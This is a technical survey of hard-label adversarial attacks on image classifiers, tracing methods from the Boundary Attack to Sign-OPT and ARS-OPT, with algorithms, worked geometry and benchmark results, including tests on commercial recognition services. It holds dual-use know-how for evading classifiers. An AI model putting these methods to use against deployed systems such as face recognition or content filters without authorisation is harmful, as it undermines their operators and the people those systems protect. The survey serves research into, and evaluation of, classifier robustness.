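# Query-efficient hard-label adversarial attacks, from the Boundary Attack to CGBA

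## The hard-label setting and how an attack's cost is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it even though a person would notice little or no change. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of VGG-19, an object-recognition neural network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a small, well-chosen change to the pixel values. Such failures worry people who deploy classifiers in cars or face recognition, and they interest researchers because they expose differences in how people and networks process images.

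An adversarial attack searches for adversarial examples. In a hard-label attack, which many papers call a decision-based attack, the attacker has the least information. They submit an image and get back only the label that the classifier ranks first. One submitted image and its returned label make one query. Since 2017 researchers have published many hard-label attacks, and they mostly judge them by how small a change to the image each one reaches for a given number of queries.

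### What the attacker sees

A classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. A white-box attacker can see the scores and the network's weights, so it can compute the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels shifts the scores fastest. Black-box attackers do not have the weights. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, sorts them mainly by what the attacker is allowed to know. A score-based attacker receives the scores for every query, so it can compare neighbouring images and estimate the gradient numerically. A transfer-based attacker trains a substitute network, sometimes on part of the victim's training data, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the victim makes the same mistake. A hard-label attacker receives only the top label, which usually stays the same after a small change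 to the image.

Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that this restricted attacker deserved attention because deployed systems rarely reveal scores, and because simple defences could stop better-informed attacks without making the classifier more robust. A designer can hide the gradient behind a non-differentiable component, disrupt numerical gradient estimates by adding randomness, or make transfer attacks less effective by training on adversarial examples from other networks. A classifier in use must still return a label, so hard-label attacks are a useful check on defences that only withhold information.

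*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides hard-label attacks into surrogate-assisted ones, which also use a second model, and surrogate-free ones, which use only the victim model's labels. The line of work from the Boundary Attack (2017) to CGBA (2023) is almost entirely surrogate-free.

An attack starts from a source image that the classifier labels correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The targeted attacker usually also has an example of the target class. In *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), for example, the attacker is given at least one correctly classified image of the target class, a perturbation threshold and a maximum number of queries, but no training data or substitute model.

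### The margin, the boundary and its shape

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write the attacker's problem in a form that serves for the whole family. For an untargeted attack, the margin S of an image x′ is

S(x′) = (highest score among the wrong classes) − (score of the correct class).

For a targeted attack, the margin S is the score of the target class minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack succeeds when S is positive. Suppose a network gives an image of a cat scores of 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for bus. The untargeted margin is −0.30, and the targeted margin for bus is −0.50. If a perturbation changes the scores to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, the untargeted margin rises to +0.02 and the targeted margin to −0.36.

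The attacker never sees these numbers. It sees only the indicator φ(x′), which is +1 if S(x′) is positive and −1 otherwise, and which it can work out from the returned label. The problem for a source image x is then

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to φ(x′) = +1.

The size of a perturbation is its l2 norm ‖·‖₂, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

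The images with S = 0 form the decision boundary, a surface with one dimension fewer than the space of images. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* that the gradient of the score difference at any point on the boundary is perpendicular to the surface, a direction called the normal vector. They also note that the shortest perturbation that changes the label meets the boundary at a right angle, which many attacks exploit. An attacker at a boundary point can therefore check how far the line from the source to that point deviates from the normal vector. If the two coincide, no small move along the boundary brings a first-order improvement, though another boundary point may be closer to the source.

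How well this works depends on curvature. To measure it at a boundary point, cut the boundary with a plane that contains the normal vector and one direction v lying along the surface. The cut is a curve, and its curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. Fawzi and colleagues compute it as

κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where F is the score difference between the two classes that meet at the boundary, ∇F its gradient and H its matrix of second derivatives. A value of zero means that the boundary is flat in that direction. They evaluated it at the nearest boundary point for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes, on two small networks. Most directions came out almost flat, and a few curved strongly.

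That finding dates from 2017. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured ResNets, a later and deeper type of network, on the same dataset, using a method that they say corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. Adversarial training, a defence that trains a network on adversarial examples, made the boundary flatter. Most important for attackers, curvature was notably larger within the directions along which the boundary lies close to the image than within random directions. An attack that treats the boundary as flat is therefore least accurate along the directions most useful to it.

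### Finding the boundary by binary search

Every attack in this family needs a point on the boundary, and binary search finds one. The attacker starts with the source image (φ = −1) and any adversarial image (φ = +1), however different from the source. The attacker then queries the midpoint between them. If the midpoint is adversarial, it replaces the adversarial end of the interval; otherwise it replaces the non-adversarial end. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold. The attacker uses the final adversarial end as the boundary point, so this point lies very slightly beyond the boundary.

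The number of queries a search needs depends on the precision required. For l2 attacks, Chen and colleagues stop when the interval is a fraction d^(−3/2) of its original length, where d is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet (a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes), has d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. The tolerance is then about one part in 58 million, which takes 26 queries. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 and needs 18. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) used about 20 queries to reach a first boundary point in targeted attacks on ImageNet, at a perturbation size of around 85. One search uses little of a query budget of thousands, but the total becomes significant when an attack repeats the search at every step.

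Binary search finds a crossing on the chosen line, but not necessarily the one nearest the source. A straight line between images can pass through several regions. In one cross-section that Fawzi and colleagues plotted, the line between two images of the same class ran through four others. Even the nearest crossing on the line may be far from the closest boundary point in the whole space, so most of an attack consists of choosing a better line.

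### Describing an image by frequencies

With 150,528 pixel values there are as many independent directions to try, and many attacks cut the number down with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The transform rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves. For a single row of N pixel values x₀, …, x_(N−1), the weight of wave number k is, up to a scaling constant,

c_k = Σ xₙ cos(πk(n + ½)/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

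The weight c₀ measures the row's overall brightness, weights with small k describe gradual shading, and weights with large k describe fine texture. For a two-dimensional image, we apply the transform to the rows and then to the columns. There are as many weights as pixels, and the inverse transform restores the image exactly. With the standard scaling, the transform also preserves l2 length, so a perturbation has the same size whether it is expressed in pixels or in weights.

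To use it, the attacker draws random values for the low-frequency weights, sets the others to zero and transforms back to get a smooth random pattern to add to the image. Reza and colleagues keep a quarter of the frequencies along each axis, which leaves 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 weights, a sixteenth of the original number. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) explain the choice by noting that low frequencies carry most of the critical information about what an image shows. They also note that, with fewer directions available, the smallest perturbation the attack can eventually reach is probably larger, so the restriction helps mainly when queries are few.

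### Measuring the result

The most common measure is the median l2 perturbation size over a set of test images, after each attack has used the same number of queries. The median keeps a few difficult images from dominating the result, but it also does not show how badly the attack does on them.

The success rate is the share of images for which the perturbation size falls below a threshold within the query budget. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* counts an attack as failed if it finds no valid example before its budget runs out. A success rate means little without its threshold, which Reza and colleagues set at 2.5 for untargeted and 12 for targeted attacks on ImageNet. These thresholds correspond to typical changes of about 1.6 and 7.9 per pixel value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Chen and colleagues point out that the classifier's accuracy under attack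 equals its original accuracy times one minus the success rate.

Both measures describe results at a single query budget. To summarise a whole run, Reza and colleagues plot the median perturbation size against the number of queries and report the area under the curve, where lower is better. Dividing the area by the budget gives the average median size over the run, so an area of 40,000 over 20,000 queries means an average of 2. Perturbations are largest at the start, so early progress strongly affects the area, and an attack can have a smaller area than another but still finish with a larger perturbation.

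Some papers report the mean squared error (MSE) instead, which is the squared l2 size divided by the number of pixel values. The conversion is

l2 = √(MSE × dimension).

This conversion also works for medians, because taking a square root does not change the order of the images, but it does not work for averages. For a 3×224×224 image, the square root of the dimension is about 388. Brendel and colleagues report a median MSE of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for their attack on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, which is an l2 size of about 0.12 at that image size.

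The figure of 0.12 assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1. The same paper describes its images on a scale from 0 to 255, but on that scale the MSE would imply a typical change of 0.0003 of one brightness step, which is not believable. Confusing the two scales changes an l2 size by a factor of 255 and an MSE by a factor of 65,025, so anyone comparing papers has to establish the scale first. Image size also matters, because the same MSE corresponds to an l2 size seven times larger on a 224×224 image than on a 32×32 one.

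Several attacks minimise the l∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The l∞ norm bounds the l2 norm but does not determine it. For example, a limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows an l2 norm of up to 12.2 on a 224×224 image.

### Why queries are scarce

With each query, the attacker learns whether φ is +1 or −1, which is at most one bit of information about a surface in 150,528 dimensions. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this minimal feedback as the reason efficient exploration is essential. The classifier's operator imposes the other limits. Maho and colleagues observe that access is usually neither free nor unlimited.

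Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's image-recognition service in 2019. At that rate, the 25,000 queries they allowed per image would have taken about 14 minutes, and a thousand images would have taken nearly ten days. A million queries per image, the order of magnitude that Maho and colleagues attribute to the first Boundary Attack experiments, would have taken more than nine hours. Chen and colleagues also expect operators to treat a burst of near-identical queries as fraud and block the sender, which would stop a query-heavy attack even if the attacker were willing to wait. Researchers who test the robustness of a paid service also have to pay for the queries they send.

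Budgets in the literature have fallen accordingly. Yuan and colleagues compare targeted l∞ attacks at 500 to 5,000 queries.

### A flat-boundary example

A small worked example lets us compare the attacks by hand. The source image is at the origin, and the boundary is flat and at distance 1 from it. In the relevant plane, the first coordinate runs along the normal vector and the second along the boundary. The margin is the first coordinate minus 1, so every point with a first coordinate above 1 is adversarial.

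Suppose binary search has produced the boundary point (1, √3), at distance 2 from the source. The line from the source to this point makes an angle of 60° with the normal vector. The best possible answer is (1, 0), at distance 1. This agrees with the rule Maho and colleagues derive for a flat boundary. If a boundary point lies at distance d from the source and at angle ψ to the normal, the nearest boundary point lies at distance d cos ψ from the source, which here is 2 × cos 60° = 1.

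A straight line from the source at angle β to the normal vector meets this boundary at a distance of 1/cos β. If an attacker searches along an estimate of the normal vector that is off by 20 degrees, it ends at a distance of 1.06, close to the optimum of 1. If the estimate is off by 60 degrees, it ends at 2, no closer than where it started. In a real image, the attacker knows only the direction to its current boundary point. The second direction needed to define the plane could lie anywhere in the 150,527 dimensions perpendicular to the first.

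## The Boundary Attack: a random walk along the decision boundary, 2017

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries small random moves to find a boundary point closer to the source image. If a move produces an image that is closer to the source and still adversarial, the attacker keeps that image. Otherwise, the attacker tries another move.

### Hard-label attacks before 2017

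Researchers studied how to fool a classifier by watching its decisions before deep networks attracted wide interest. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) considers a spammer who sends test messages to a dummy e-mail account to see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer wants to find the smallest change that gets a message through. Lowd and Meek had solved this problem for linear classifiers in 2005 by reconstructing the boundary from queries. Nelson and colleagues extended the result to any two-class classifier in which one class forms a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Their algorithms find a change within a chosen factor of the smallest possible, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

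These methods depend on convexity. Suppose the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. All messages within a given distance of the original then form a diamond, and each corner changes a single feature. If the filter blocks every corner and the blocked set is convex, it must block everything inside the diamond too, so the spammer knows that any successful change must be larger. Deep networks need not have convex decision regions, and the mixed curvature that Paiton and colleagues later measured in ResNets rules out convexity on either side of the boundary. Even with convexity, a diamond in 150,528 dimensions has 301,056 corners to check.

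*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on deep networks that uses only the labels they output. The attacker collects a few images, for example ten of each handwritten digit, has the target label them, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then moves each image a small step in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, and has the target label the new images too. Each round roughly doubles the training set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Finally, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of these images. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively.

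Brendel and colleagues accepted that the method works when images of the same class look very similar, as handwritten digits do, but noted that nobody had shown it to work on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The substitute model has to approximate the target's boundaries from a small set of synthetic images, which is much harder for photographs in 1,000 classes.

An attacker can also move in a random direction until the label changes, but Brendel and colleagues dismissed this method because its perturbations are orders of magnitude too large. The flat-boundary example shows why. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the normal vector is typically about 1/388, so if the nearest boundary point is at distance 1, a line in that direction meets the boundary at a distance of about 388. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never meet it.

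### The algorithm

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that is already adversarial, usually very far from the source image, and moves towards the source. Most earlier attacks started at the source and moved outwards until the label changed. For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 255 until the classifier returns a wrong label. For a targeted attack, they start from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. The reference implementation is in Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks. According to its documentation, *Decision-based attacks*, the default is instead to blend the source with random noise until the label changes.

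Let x be the source, xₖ the current adversarial image and r the distance between them. Each step then runs as follows.

1. Draw Gaussian noise, with one independent random value for each pixel value. This makes every direction equally likely.
2. Remove the part of the noise that points along the line to the source and rescale the rest to length δr. Call the result η. It points sideways as seen from the source.
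3. Add η to xₖ and pull the sum back onto the sphere of radius r around the source: z = x + (xₖ + η − x)/√(1 + δ²). The image has now moved sideways without getting closer or farther away.
4. Move a small fraction ε of the way towards the source: y = z + ε(x − z). The distance is now (1 − ε)r.
5. Query y. If it is adversarial, it becomes the new current image. If not, the attacker stays at xₖ and draws new noise.

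The attacker also clips pixel values that fall outside the valid range. Sampling evenly from all perturbations that meet the conditions on range, length and progress is difficult in practice, so Brendel and colleagues approximate it with the steps above. The procedure is a form of rejection sampling, in which the attacker generates random proposals, tests them and discards those that fail.

Only the test in step 5 involves the classifier, so the attacker can use a different criterion, such as requiring that the correct class drop out of the top five or that a speech recogniser make more than a set number of word errors. The attack needs only an input that already satisfies the criterion, not the criterion's gradient.

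### How the two step sizes adapt

The attack has two important settings, the sideways step δ and the source step ε, both relative to the current distance. Both start at 0.01 in Foolbox. If ε stayed at 0.01 and every proposal succeeded, 69 steps would halve the distance. But most steps of that size fail near the source, so the attack adjusts both settings as it runs.

To adjust δ, the attacker queries the image after the sideways move, before any step towards the source. If the boundary is flat and passes through the current image, about half of these moves should stay adversarial, because the noise is equally likely to produce a direction or its opposite, and only one of the two leads to the adversarial side. If far fewer than half succeed, the boundary bends noticeably over the length of the step, so the attacker reduces δ. If about half or more succeed, the attacker can increase δ.

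The flat-boundary example adds a complication. The sphere itself is curved, so a long sideways move along it bends back towards the source. From the boundary point (1, √3), a sideways move in the unit direction v stays adversarial roughly when

v₁ > δ/4,

where v₁ is the component of v along the normal vector. For a random direction, v₁ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.0022. With δ = 0.001 the threshold is 0.00025, and about 46% of moves succeed. With δ = 0.01 it is 0.0025, and only 13% succeed, although the boundary is perfectly flat. A low success rate can therefore mean that δ is too large for the sphere, and not that the boundary is curved. Either way, reducing δ is the right response.

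If the sideways move succeeds, the attacker takes the source step and queries again. The attacker also tracks how often these source steps succeed, reducing ε when too few do and increasing it when too many do. Foolbox multiplies or divides the step sizes by 1.5. thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.boundary*, a separate implementation from a group at Tsinghua University, increases the step sizes when the success rate is above 50% and reduces them when it is below 20%. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero, because no measurable step towards the source then succeeds.

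### Perturbation sizes beside white-box attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the untargeted attack with three white-box attacks. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves along it until the label changes. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a long gradient-based optimisation from several starting points. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 250 images for each of three ImageNet networks. The figures are median MSEs, so lower is better.

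| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

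The Boundary Attack had the smallest median squared perturbation length on CIFAR-10 and the second smallest everywhere else. The relative differences are smaller when length isn't squared. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's typical perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's. Its largest gap was on MNIST, where its typical perturbation was 28% longer than the best attack's.

Brendel and colleagues left the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default settings, which weakens the comparison. On all three ImageNet networks it did worse than DeepFool, which needs far less computation, and this suggests that the defaults did not suit these networks. The table is good evidence that an attacker who sees only labels can get close to ordinary white-box attacks, but weaker evidence that such an attacker can match a carefully tuned one.

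The targeted test used the next class in numerical order as the target on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a random class on ImageNet. Carlini-Wagner found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack on all three networks: 4.8 × 10⁻³ against 6.5 × 10⁻³ on MNIST, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ against 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, and 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ against 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ on VGG-19. The relative gap was largest on VGG-19, where the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 32% longer. Forcing a particular label also required much larger perturbations than forcing any wrong one. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's targeted perturbations were nearly six times as long as its untargeted ones.

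When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, the runs ended in essentially two different perturbations of similar size. The starting noise therefore had little effect on the perturbation's size, at least on that image.

### What the walk costs

Brendel and colleagues compared the attacks by counting passes through ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes a gradient. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed no backward passes but 1,200,000 forward passes, each of which is a query for a hard-label attacker.

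That count is for a run to convergence, but the perturbation becomes hard to see much earlier. In one targeted example, the attacker starts with a photograph of a Dalmatian and gradually changes it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After around 10,000 queries, people clearly recognise a cat and see no trace of the dog, but the network still classifies the image as a Dalmatian.

The flat-boundary example shows why the attack starts quickly and finishes slowly. A source step succeeds only if the sideways move before it has gained enough room. At distance 2, with the best choice of δ, a sideways draw one standard deviation better than average allows a source step of about 0.00001 of the distance. Roughly one draw in six is that good, so if every step starts exactly on the boundary, reducing the distance by 1% takes around 6,000 draws. At distance 20, an equally good draw allows a relative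 step 133 times larger. Sideways moves gain a lot of room far from the source, where the line from the source to the current image runs at a shallow angle to the boundary, but almost none as that line approaches the boundary's normal vector.

Even the early progress is too slow for many purposes. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the attack typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries to match white-box attacks. In a targeted test on an ImageNet network, with 15,000 queries per image, the attack reduced the perturbation below an l2 norm of 25.89 for only 33% of 1,000 images. That norm corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 13 brightness steps out of 255.

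### Defensive distillation

Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to work where a defence hides the gradient, and they tested this on defensive distillation, a defence from 2016. Classifiers usually turn their raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Defensive distillation divides the raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying it:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

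The defender trains a network at a high temperature T, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then uses the second network with T = 1.

With two classes and T = 20, the network needs raw scores that differ by about 60 to express 95% confidence during training, because the softmax divides the difference by T, giving 60/20 = 3. In use, T = 1, so the difference stays at 60 and the probability of the losing class falls to about 10⁻²⁶. The gradient of the usual training loss is proportional to that probability, so it practically vanishes. This reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then showed that the networks had only appeared robust, since computing gradients from the raw scores returned the success rate to almost 100%.

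Dividing all scores by the same temperature leaves their order unchanged, so the decision boundary stays where it was and the temperature does not hinder an attacker who uses only labels. In the test, FGSM failed on the distilled networks, while the median squared size of the Boundary Attack's perturbations rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call these sizes "fairly similar". That description fits MNIST, where the perturbations grew by about 8% in length, but on CIFAR-10 they grew by about half, so distillation may have moved the boundary somewhat there. Bethge Lab's later summary, *2.1 Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, presents the test as confirmation that label-only attacks can succeed where gradient masking defeats others. Brendel and colleagues also hoped that their attack would cope with randomised classifiers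 and robust training, but the 2017 paper tests neither.

### The Clarifai test

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models run by Clarifai, an image-recognition company. One recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. The models returned confidence scores, but the researchers passed only the top name to the attack. They cropped photographs to 100×100 pixels and counted an image as adversarial if the model returned a different name or none.

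The models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few images, including logos of Shell and SAP, needed a mean squared change of only about 10⁻⁷, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Most needed between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of 8 to 26 brightness steps out of 255, and some showed slight visible noise. The researchers chose the images and published five per model, without a success rate or query count. The test therefore shows that the attack can work on a closed commercial service, but gives little indication of how often it would succeed or how many queries it would need.

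### The information in a rejected proposal

Chen and colleagues attributed part of the Boundary Attack's query count to how it handles failed proposals. When a proposal fails, the attacker returns to the previous image and draws new noise. The attack uses success rates to adjust its step sizes but discards the failed direction, even though the proposal's label shows which side of the boundary it lies on.

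In the flat-boundary example with δ = 0.001, a fresh sideways move from (1, √3) stays adversarial 46% of the time. If a move has just failed, the exact opposite move succeeds about 84% of the time, because a direction that leads out of the adversarial region usually leads into it when reversed. The Boundary Attack doesn't use this information and instead draws a fresh move, with a 46% chance of success. Accepted directions don't influence the next draw either. Brendel and colleagues suggested using recent successes and failures to guide the proposals. From qFool in 2019 onwards, a series of attacks combined the labels of many small random moves, including failed ones, into an estimate of the normal vector.

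## Better proposals and searches over directions, 2018 to 2026

An attacker can reduce the number of queries the Boundary Attack needs without estimating the normal vector. One way is to keep the random walk but draw better proposals, and the other is to replace the walk with a search for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the source. Researchers tried both in 2018 and were still publishing new versions of the direction search in 2026.

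### Biased proposals

The Boundary Attack's noise favours no direction over another. Brunner and colleagues pointed out that an attacker knows something about images before sending any query, and they built this knowledge into the noise. Their Biased Boundary Attack makes three changes:

- The attacker draws Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, which consists mostly of low frequencies.
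- The attacker multiplies the noise at each pixel by the current difference between the adversarial image and the source. This avoids disturbing regions that already match, where the walk would have to undo any change later.
- The attacker computes a gradient on a surrogate model, removes the part that points along the line to the source, and mixes the rest into the noise: η′ = (1 − w)η + wp, where p is the remaining gradient and w is usually at most 0.5.

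The flat-boundary example shows why low frequencies can help. If the normal vector lies entirely within the 9,408 lowest-frequency directions, a random draw from those directions typically has a component of 1/97 along the normal vector. This is four times the typical component for an unrestricted draw, 1/388.

In the targeted ImageNet test, Perlin noise alone raised the walk's success rate at 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%, the mask alone raised it to 44%, and the surrogate alone to 38%. Perlin noise and the mask together reached 80%, and adding the surrogate brought this to 85%, so most of the gain came without it. The surrogate was weak, since an ordinary transfer attack with a similar budget succeeded on only 9% of images. A bad surrogate gradient only slows the walk, because the random noise still covers the other directions.

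Better surrogates helped more in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which allowed 1,000 queries per 64×64 image. Against the five strongest defending models, Perlin noise reduced the median l2 size of targeted perturbations from 20.2 to 15.1. Adding gradients from two surrogate networks, one of them adversarially trained, reduced it to 9.5.

In 2019, Dong and colleagues introduced an evolutionary attack on face recognition that adapts the covariance of its noise, which describes how strongly the noise varies along each direction. The attack uses successful moves to adjust the distribution from which it draws the next ones.

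*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* retested the biased and evolutionary attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Against Inception-v4, a convolutional network, the biased attack with a surrogate reached a mean l2 perturbation of 28.4 after 2,000 untargeted queries, compared with 42.7 for the evolutionary attack. After 10,000 queries the evolutionary attack was ahead, with a mean of 10.8 compared with 14.2. The biased attack can use its knowledge about images from the first query, while the evolutionary attack needs time to learn a covariance. Against a Swin Transformer, which processes images as patches, the evolutionary attack was still slightly behind after 10,000 queries.

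### OPT: measuring the distance along a line

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the walk with an optimisation problem. Their attack, usually called OPT, assigns a distance to every direction θ from the source x:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ is adversarial.

The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g. In the flat-boundary example, g is 2 for a direction at 60° to the normal vector and falls to its minimum of 1 at 0°.

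The distance g, unlike the label, usually changes gradually as the line turns, so the attacker can minimise it with standard methods that need only function values. The classifier doesn't need to have a gradient either, so Cheng and colleagues could also use OPT on gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify by combining many yes-or-no rules. They found barely visible perturbations within 30,000 queries.

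Each round of OPT runs as follows.

1. Measure g(θ) by binary search. The boundary is usually close to where it was in the previous round, so the attacker moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two tested points, then halves that interval.
2. Draw a random Gaussian vector u and measure g(θ + βu) in the same way, with β = 0.005.
3. Multiply u by the rate of change, [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)]/β. Average the result over 20 draws to estimate the gradient of g.
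4. Turn θ against the estimated gradient, testing several step sizes to find one that reduces g.

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, OPT reached an average l2 perturbation size of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000. OPT reached 3.11 with 237,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 with 261,000. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack reached 1.94.

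Brunner and colleagues found the opposite order in their targeted test, where OPT succeeded on only 7% of images, far fewer than the unbiased Boundary Attack. The two results are compatible because each round of OPT makes good progress but takes hundreds of queries, so a budget of 15,000 queries allows few rounds.

### Sign-OPT: one query per sample

OPT uses most of its queries to measure how much g changes. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) observed in *Sign-OPT* that one query is enough to tell whether g rises or falls. The attacker turns the line slightly and tests the point at the old distance, g(θ). If that point is adversarial, the boundary must be closer along the new line, so the turn was an improvement. If the point still has the correct label, the boundary is farther away.

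In the flat-boundary example, Sign-OPT needs one query where OPT needs 17. The search starts from the boundary point (1, √3), where g = 2, and turns the line by a sideways step of 0.001 of its length, in a direction one standard deviation better than average. The distance to the boundary falls from 2 to about 1.999992. To measure this change to within a tenth of its size, OPT uses two queries to find an interval about 0.02 wide that contains the boundary, and 15 more to halve the interval until it is narrow enough. Sign-OPT only tests the new line at distance 2, where a wrong label shows that the boundary is now closer.

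Sign-OPT then estimates the gradient as

ĝ = Σ sign[g(θ + εu) − g(θ)] · u, summed over the random vectors u.

A sign carries less information than an exact change, so Sign-OPT needs more samples for an equally good estimate. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* derives the average squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients with signs, which is (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d for q mutually perpendicular samples in d dimensions. With exact changes it is q/d. On a 224×224 image, 20 exact changes give a typical cosine of 0.0115 and take about 340 queries, at 17 each. With signs, about 31 queries give the same cosine, and 340 give 0.038.

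This elevenfold reduction applies only to the gradient estimate. Both attacks also use queries to choose a step size and to measure g once per round. Cheng and colleagues report a five- to tenfold reduction overall, from tests on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested SVM-OPT, a variant that solves for the shortest vector consistent with all the observed signs, and found it about as efficient as the simple sum.

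Sign-OPT performs better in experiments than its convergence guarantee suggests. The bound on the gradient norm includes a term proportional to d/√Q, where d is the input dimension and Q is the number of samples per round. This term is very large for an ImageNet image with a few hundred samples per round, and running more rounds doesn't reduce it.

### Momentum and surrogate gradients, 2025

Sign-OPT estimates a new gradient in every round and discards it afterward. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* introduced ARS-OPT in December 2025, which keeps both the current direction θ and a second direction m that accumulates past estimates. Each round starts from a point between the two, (1 − α)θ + αm, and estimates the gradient there from signs that take one query each. One binary search along the combined estimate recovers the size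 of the change. The attacker then makes a small update to θ and a much larger one to m. The PARS-OPT variant adds gradients from surrogate models to the sampled directions.

The paper proves that, for an idealised version of the algorithm, the gap to the best distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two inputs never exceeds the average of its values at those inputs. This assumption fails even for a flat boundary, so the evidence for momentum comes from experiments. For example, the vectors (0.2, 0) and (1, √3) have distances of 1 and 2, but their midpoint, (0.6, 0.87), has a distance of 1.76, above the average of 1.5.

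The table gives mean l2 perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The suffix S means the attacker samples from a 3×56×56 subspace. QEBA (2020) estimates the normal vector and also uses a subspace. The 13 baselines included CGBA-H, the variant that Reza and colleagues designed for targeted attacks, but not CGBA itself.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
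|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
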